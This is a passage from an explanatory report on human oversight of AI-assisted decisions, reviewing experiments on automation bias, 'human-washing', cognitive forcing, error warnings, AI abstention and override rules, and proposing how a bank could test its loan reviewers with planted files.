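The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals and held group workshops with some of them. Participants distinguished their own biases from those of their company and of society, but saw their role as representing their employer. One German finance professional asked whose perspective the AI should take and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some participants would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of the company's strategy.

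Even a loan officer who notices that a recommendation is biased may leave it in place because she thinks correcting it is not her job. Training her to recognise automation bias would not change that, although a clear instruction from the bank might. Participants asked for such instructions, particularly on when to override an AI. One participant described an arrangement in which staff could depart from a system's risk assessment if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their decision.

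The 13 were volunteers from a group of 1,411, and they described their attitudes in interviews where nothing depended on their answers. The interviews show that some professionals think this way, but not how many. They also cannot explain the results of the experiment, in which the professionals worked for their own pay and had no employer to satisfy.

### False reassurance

A human reviewer may make a decision seem fairer even if they correct nothing. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 people in total. Participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

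People considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

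Participants may have had good reason to value a human with the final say. A judge who usually accepts a recommendation might still intervene in an exceptional case, and a defendant may reasonably want someone who can be held responsible. But the amount of scrutiny made worryingly little difference. If the public does not distinguish careful review from a glance, a court or bank gains little public approval by paying for careful review.

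Such reassurance could leave people worse off than having no reviewer. Suppose a system wrongly refuses loans to 100 people. Without a reviewer, half of them appeal, and the bank corrects every mistake that someone appeals against, so 50 people get their loans. Now the bank adds a reviewer who catches 10 of the errors. If only 30% of the remaining 90 people appeal because they believe that a person has considered their case, another 27 get their loans, making 37 in total. More generally, if a reviewer catches a share c of the errors and the share of people who appeal falls from a to a′, review helps only when

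c + (1 − c)a′ > a

In this example, the reviewer does more harm than good if the appeal rate falls below about 44%. The numbers are invented, and Chen and colleagues measured opinions about fairness, not whether people appealed. But the example shows that a reviewer can catch a few errors and still do more harm than good.

If a regulator mistakes a token reviewer for a real one, it treats the decision as outside Article 22, and the applicant loses that article's safeguards. An organisation that counts on reviewers to catch errors may test its system less thoroughly. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

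### Review that institutions test and support

Human review can be useful despite these failures. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a tool when it displayed the wrong score, and a minority of bail judges improved on an algorithm by overriding it. Defenders of oversight can argue that an institution should find out whether its reviewers improve decisions and give them what they need to do so.

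Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies already treat officials this way, by limiting their terms, dividing their powers and letting courts review their decisions. For AI, reviewers would have to justify their decisions, serve for a limited period and share important decisions with others. Outsiders could see and challenge the reviewers' work. Laux also distinguishes reviewers who can influence a decision before it is made from those who check afterwards, for example by examining logs. The latter can look for biases too slight to show in a single case.

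The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers lacked real freedom to override the system, and Robodebt's targets undermined the intentions that the role requires. The AI Act addresses reviewers' intentions less directly than the other three conditions, although the Commission's experiment suggests that reviewers' own preferences can affect decisions even when the AI is fair.

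*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continually and rigorously assess whether human control is effective. Such assessments would answer the objection that human review gives false reassurance better than training or written procedures alone, because a bank would have to show that its reviewers corrected more errors than they introduced. The bank would also have to compare decisions for different groups, since reviewers could raise overall accuracy while treating women or foreigners worse.

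An assessment might show that the reviewers make decisions worse. During negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere when doing so would increase risks or reduce performance, but the final Article 14 contains no such exception. Once the rules apply, a bank in that position could not simply remove its reviewers. It would have to improve the review or stop using the system.

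## Design measures for human oversight and how they have performed

If a bank's reviewers make its decisions worse, the bank can change how it presents the AI's advice, what it lets reviewers do with that advice, or what they learn about the results. Which change will help depends on how the reviewers are responding. Asking for more scrutiny does little for a reviewer who already sees the errors but is afraid to correct them, and it may lead one who already overrides the advice too often to do so even more.

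### Deciding before seeing the advice

The bank can hide the recommendation until an officer has entered a decision, to make sure that she forms her own view. Researchers call this cognitive forcing because it interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Other versions make people wait for the advice or ask for it.

Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with two that only displayed explanations, in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the designs may do least for the reviewers most inclined to accept advice unread. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the designs also made people less likely to follow correct advice.

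Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 80 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They had help from an AI system with 92.5% accuracy, whose answer appeared automatically for half the pairs and only on request for the other half. When they had the choice, people asked for the answer on 27% of pairs and tended to follow it. Having to ask made them less accurate when the AI was right, did not make them significantly more accurate when it was wrong, and made no difference to their overall accuracy. In a later experiment,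 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They followed it less, but their overall accuracy again did not improve.

The system gave wrong answers for only 12 of the 160 pairs, so reviewers had little to gain from following it less. Twelve errors were also too few to detect a modest improvement in catching them. Having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer should be more useful when the system is wrong more often and reviewers can see why it is wrong.

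The main drawback is the extra time, since the officer has to work through each file as if there were no system. Patients do seem to value an independent assessment. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of AI in diagnosis disappeared when the doctor in the story made one before looking at the AI's output. The evidence above suggests that assessing the case first may reassure patients more than it protects them.

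Explanations are the other common remedy for accepting AI advice without checking it. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. An officer could quickly check the income figure the system used if the explanation showed it next to the payslip, but checking a list of forty weighted variables would take her as long as judging the application herself.

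### Warning reviewers about errors

A warning takes almost no effort to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested two kinds of warning in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI system labelled 60 samples and got ten of them wrong, all with the same nearly even mix of colours. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants judged 25 more samples alone.

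The table shows how often people misjudged samples with that mix. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its two versions.

| Experiment | What people read about AI errors | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
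| Second | General warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |
| Second | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments. In the third, warned and unwarned participants followed the AI's errors about equally often, and both groups did far worse than people who had no AI.

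Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the groups told each rate did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI advice, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the lasting benefit is uncertain.

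A reviewer can know how often a system is wrong without knowing which cases to check. In the first experiment, the people who had read nothing about errors estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, against an actual 17%), yet they followed its errors most often. A warning that the system did poorly on nearly even samples would have told them which cases to check. But when the European Commission's researchers specifically warned professionals that their AI used gender and nationality, the warning made no detectable difference.

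In the first experiment, the warning did not make people reject correct advice. An inaccurate warning can still do harm. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people trusted a fair model less when a warning described it as biased.

### Withholding advice that would add little

A designer can also set a system to give no advice when it is unsure or unlikely to help, which researchers call AI abstention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how abstention affects people's response to the advice they still receive. In the preregistered experiment, 455 people each made eight financial decisions. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers compared how often people switched to the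 AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves highly on financial skill (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they switched from a poor first answer. Those who always received advice switched 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 61% to 67%. The decline among the others was not significant.

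The self-rated experts also found the task less of a mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, rating it 2.1 on a five-point scale instead of 2.6. Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that this lower burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance. That leaves most of the increase unexplained, although they think the lower burden is the reason for it.

Abstention therefore looks more useful for confident people who reject good advice than for reviewers who accept too much. The experiment could not show whether abstention helps people catch errors, because all of the advice was sound. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would abstain, although they had told participants that it gave advice when its input would be beneficial. In practice, a system that abstained when unsure would leave reviewers without advice on the hardest cases.

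### Letting doubts change the decision

An officer who already doubts a recommendation needs to know when she may override it and that she will not suffer for a reasonable mistake. Measures that only increase her doubt help little. Few studies seem to have directly tested clear override rules or protection for reasonable mistakes, so the case for them relies mostly on explanations of why people follow advice they doubt.

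In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for oversight in which a reviewer can intervene only if she understands enough to see that action is needed and has enough control to take it. They warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. A bank could avoid this by writing down when an officer may approve a loan that the system recommended refusing, for example if the system counted a repaid loan as unpaid. Such a list makes it easier for officers to justify overriding the system, but they may come to think they cannot do so for errors that are not on it.

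The decision form can also let the loan officer accept only part of a recommendation. For example, she could accept the risk estimate but offer a smaller loan instead of refusing. As with the sepsis treatments, the danger is that neither she nor the system may have properly assessed the resulting combination.

If she were protected from blame, she would follow a recommendation only when it had at least a 50% chance of being right, up from 25% in the earlier calculation. Banks can unintentionally make overriding riskier than following by auditing only overrides. If auditors also checked a sample of the recommendations she followed, and judged both kinds of decision by what she could have known, following would no longer be the safe choice.

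Referral to a second person gives her another option. Suppose again that a right decision is worth 1 to her, a wrong one 0, and overriding a right recommendation costs 2 in blame. A colleague decides referred cases correctly with probability s, and referring costs her k in time and trouble. If she thinks the recommendation has a probability p of being right, she will refer the file when

s − k > p and s − k > 1 − 3p

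If the colleague is right 90% of the time and referring carries a penalty of 0.2, she will refer any file where p is between 10% and 70%. That includes a recommendation she thinks is only 30% likely to be right, which she would otherwise follow. If the penalty is 0.6, because referring means filling in a long form and irritating a manager, she will refer only when p is between about 23% and 30%. If there is no penalty, she will refer almost everything she is less than 90% sure of, and her colleague won't have time to read it all. The colleague should judge the file before seeing the recommendation or the officer's opinion, because either could sway the second judgement.

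Doubts too weak to change a single decision can still be useful when combined. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people such as developers look for problems across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. If thirty officers each had mild doubts about the scores for self-employed applicants, that would be a good reason to investigate how the system scores them.

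### Showing where the system is strong and weak

People may reject good advice because they don't know where the system is reliable. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling them would help. The 272 participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Four groups had help from an AI that was correct for 32 of the 40, each with different information about it. One of these groups saw an estimate of how accurate the AI was for similar people, made by a second model trained on the AI's mistakes.

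| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after reading that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Following every prediction would have given 80%, and these groups exceeded that by about one decision in 40. The researchers recruited the people without AI separately instead of assigning them at random, so comparisons with them are less reliable than comparisons among the other four groups.

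Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the confidence figure or the accuracy for similar people had more than twice the odds of following the AI when it was right. The odds of following it when it was wrong did not change significantly overall, but the effect depended on what the information suggested. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the information suggested caution for four and confidence for the other four. Where it suggested caution, the odds of following the error fell by roughly 40–45%. Where it suggested confidence, the odds were 2.8 times as high with the confidence figure and 1.9 times as high with the accuracy for similar people.

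The benefit of such information therefore depends on how accurate it is. If a bank tells officers that its score is reliable for salaried applicants, they will be less likely to question the score when a salaried applicant's file contains a mistake. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describes a similar pattern in one study, where showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI was highly certain.

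### Power to adjust the output

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether these adjustments improve the forecasts. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American school students had ranked in a mathematics test. They chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. Some had to submit the predictions unchanged, while others could adjust them freely.

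People chose the model in 66% of cases when they could not adjust its predictions and in 73% when they could. Those who could adjust the predictions were also more confident in what they submitted, but their predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

Participants adjusted 63% of the predictions, but they changed the least accurate ones slightly less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the more accurate predictions. When they changed a prediction, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller.

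Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". That is a little harsh, because the participants had only the information the model had used, so they could not tell when a student had done far better than the profile suggested. An officer who can telephone an applicant has a better chance of catching such errors.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, letting people adjust the advice improved accuracy mainly because they relied less on their own worse judgement. In Zurich, the alternative was advice of the same quality, so greater uptake could not improve accuracy, and the adjustments reduced it. Allowing adjustments is therefore likely to help a bank if its staff would otherwise ignore a good system. If they already use it, limiting the size of adjustments would reduce the damage from poor ones, but it would also stop a knowledgeable officer from correcting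 a large error. The bank could instead require a reason or a second signature for large adjustments.

### Making advice usable

Some people who wanted to follow Yang and colleagues' guidance did not know which criteria to put first. Yang and colleagues say that designers of future systems should reconsider how much information to present, but did not test a shorter display. A designer can work out how much a shorter list would lose.

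Suppose a model gives repayment history a weight of 1.0, income 0.8, existing debts 0.6, time in the current job 0.2 and time at the current address 0.1. Each factor counts for or against the applicant, and a total above zero means approval. The last two factors can change the total by at most 0.3. The first three always add up to at least 0.4 above or below zero, so an officer who uses only those three will always reach the model's decision. If the weights were closer together, the last two factors could change the decision in some cases, and the bank could send those for a full review. If the guidance is meant to improve fairness, the designer would also have to check that the shorter list still narrows the gap between groups.

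Advice is also easier to use if it names an action. "Offer €4,000 over three years" leaves less to work out than "reduce exposure in line with risk band D". The medical review reports a study in which clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it described its findings neutrally. But people may also find wrong instructions easier to follow.

Practice helps people fit advice into a larger task, as it did in the kitchen game, but they have to practice the task itself. The same review found that general knowledge of AI did not affect the quality of decisions in one study and reduced it in another. Loan officers can't wait years to find out whether borrowers repay, so a bank would have to train them on old cases with known outcomes.

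### Deliberation and acceptance

Based on their experiment, Yang and colleagues argue that the key to getting people to adjust their criteria is to let them deliberate on the AI's information, not to convince them to accept its guidance. If so, a bank should care less about whether officers agree with the system than whether they think through its reasons.

The results support this claim for reflection. But the aim was fairer decisions, and decisions were no fairer with the guidance than with the bias figures alone.

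The experiment also did not test deliberation separately. Only one group saw criteria, so the content of the guidance may have made the difference. A proper test would give everyone the same criteria and ask only some of them to weigh each one before deciding. The closest result comes from a study that *First Impressions* (2026) describes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced reliance on wrong advice and made predictions of diabetes more accurate. Those predictions could be right or wrong, whereas Yang and colleagues' participants had no such standard for deciding whether country of origin was a fair criterion.

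People who think hard about advice can still go wrong if they cannot tell how much to change. Yang and colleagues attribute some participants' overcorrection to guidance that left this decision to them. The percentages on the screen may also have contributed. The researchers calculated them from the first 100 judgements and the later sets of 20, but the paper does not make clear whether they pooled all of these. If they did, someone who began with a gap of 13.2 points and then judged both groups equally would still have seen a gap of 11 points after 20 further profiles and 6.6 points after 100. Seeing that remaining gap would naturally lead people to keep correcting.

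Showing only the latest 20 judgements would not solve this, because with about 7 White and 13 non-White people in each set, chance alone would typically move the gap by around 18 points. Designers would do better to wait for more judgements, show a range instead of a single figure, and tell people to stop adjusting once the range includes zero.

Deliberation is worth encouraging when people have something to check the advice against and can tell when they have corrected it enough. Deliberation alone is a poor measure of success, because a reviewer can think carefully about every file and still make worse decisions.

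### Testing the review of loan refusals

A bank can find out which response is most common among its own reviewers before it chooses a remedy. Suppose its system recommends refusing certain loans and offering each applicant a smaller one, which the officer has to work out from the applicant's risk band. The officer reviews each recommendation in three steps:

1. She reads the file without the recommendation and enters "approve", "refuse" or "undecided".
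2. She sees the recommendation and its reasons, then marks whether she doubts it and whether she intends to follow it fully, partly or not at all.
3. She makes the final decision. If she has followed advice she doubted, or has not done what she intended, she picks a reason, such as "policy", "not sure enough" or "could not work out the amount".

The bank needs cases where it knows whether the advice is right, but it seldom learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. It therefore plants invented files among the real ones. In some, the system's recommendation is wrong because of a factual mistake that officers can find in the file, such as counting a repaid loan as unpaid. In the others, the recommendation applies the bank's lending rules correctly. The officers know that some files are tests but not which ones, and no real applicant is affected.

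Suppose each of four teams receives 100 planted files among 2,000 real ones, and the recommendations in 20 of the planted files are wrong. Only about 1% of each team's files then contain a planted error, which should not make officers unusually suspicious.

| Team | Wrong advice doubted (of 20) | Wrong advice not followed (of 20) | Right advice officers meant to reject (of 80) | Right advice not followed (of 80) |
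|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| South | 15 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| East | 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| West | 3 | 8 | 3 | 32 |

North and South look identical from their final decisions alone, and so do East and West. Officers in North rarely doubt anything, so their main problem is unexamined acceptance. The remedy depends on their first decisions. If they first entered "approve" for 14 of the 20 wrong refusals, they gave up right answers, and the bank could require a reason whenever someone abandons a first decision. If they first entered it for only 3, they cannot spot the errors and need training or better information.

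South's officers doubt most of the wrong refusals but uphold them anyway. If the reason they usually give is "policy", the bank should clarify when they may override a refusal. If the reason is usually "not sure enough", the bank should make it easier to refer cases.

East's officers reject right and wrong advice at the same rate, 40%, so there is no sign that they know better than the system when they override it. They need to see how their past overrides turned out and where the system is reliable. West's officers depart from the advice just as often, but they usually mean to follow it. Many of their departures are miscalculated loan offers, which the bank can prevent by having the system display the amount.

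The bank should then try each remedy with half of a team, chosen at random, and plant new files. It should not be satisfied if officers merely override more. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI interfaces with two measures that separate willingness from skill. If H is the share of wrong advice a team overrides, F is the share of right advice it overrides, and Z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

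sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means the team is better at telling wrong advice from right, and a lower c means it is more willing to override advice, whether right or wrong.

North starts with H = 2/20 and F = 2/80, which gives a d′ of 0.68 and a c of 1.62. Suppose that after a warning about AI errors, its officers override 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 14 of the 80 right ones. They now catch four times as many errors, but d′ is still 0.68 and c has fallen to 0.59, so they are more willing to override but no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. If every override of wrong advice corrects it, the team's right decisions fall from 80 to 74.

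Twenty planted errors are enough to reveal large differences between teams but not to judge individuals. For a whole team, a result of 2 out of 20 is still compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 30%. The bank should also leave out the questions about doubt for a random share of the files, to check whether those questions change the decisions. Planted factual mistakes cannot reveal a slight bias against women, so the bank has to look for that across all its decisions.

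### Time, workload and skill

Most of these measures add time to work that the system was supposed to speed up. If an officer reviews 60 files a day and deciding before seeing the system's advice adds three minutes to each, the measure takes three hours a day. Using it on a random tenth of the files takes 18 minutes. It then directly protects only those files, but the bank can still learn from them how its officers respond to the advice.

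Overloaded reviewers may stop using AI advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of hospital radiologists in which those in two of three departments ignored AI results because reconciling them with their own judgement was too demanding. Adding forms, warnings and explanations to a busy day could have the same effect.

A reviewer who is less skilled than the system is harder to help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found AI support especially promising for inexperienced clinicians, but accuracy across the whole sample was 62.5% when the suggestion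 was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

The task also becomes harder as systems improve. If a system is right a share q of the time, acting on doubt alone helps only when a reviewer's rate of doubting wrong advice, divided by her rate of doubting right advice, is more than

q / (1 − q)

This ratio was 4 in the earlier example, where the system was right 80% of the time. It is 19 for a system that is right 95% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99%. Few people could meet that standard by reading the same file as the system, however well the bank designed the screen.

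Such a reviewer can still help by finding out things the system doesn't know, such as whether a payslip is genuine or why an applicant has a gap in employment. Other staff can compare refusal rates and errors across groups of applicants. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings effective oversight may not be humanly possible. A bank in that position would have to limit what the system decides, because a better review process could not make up for errors its reviewers cannot see.
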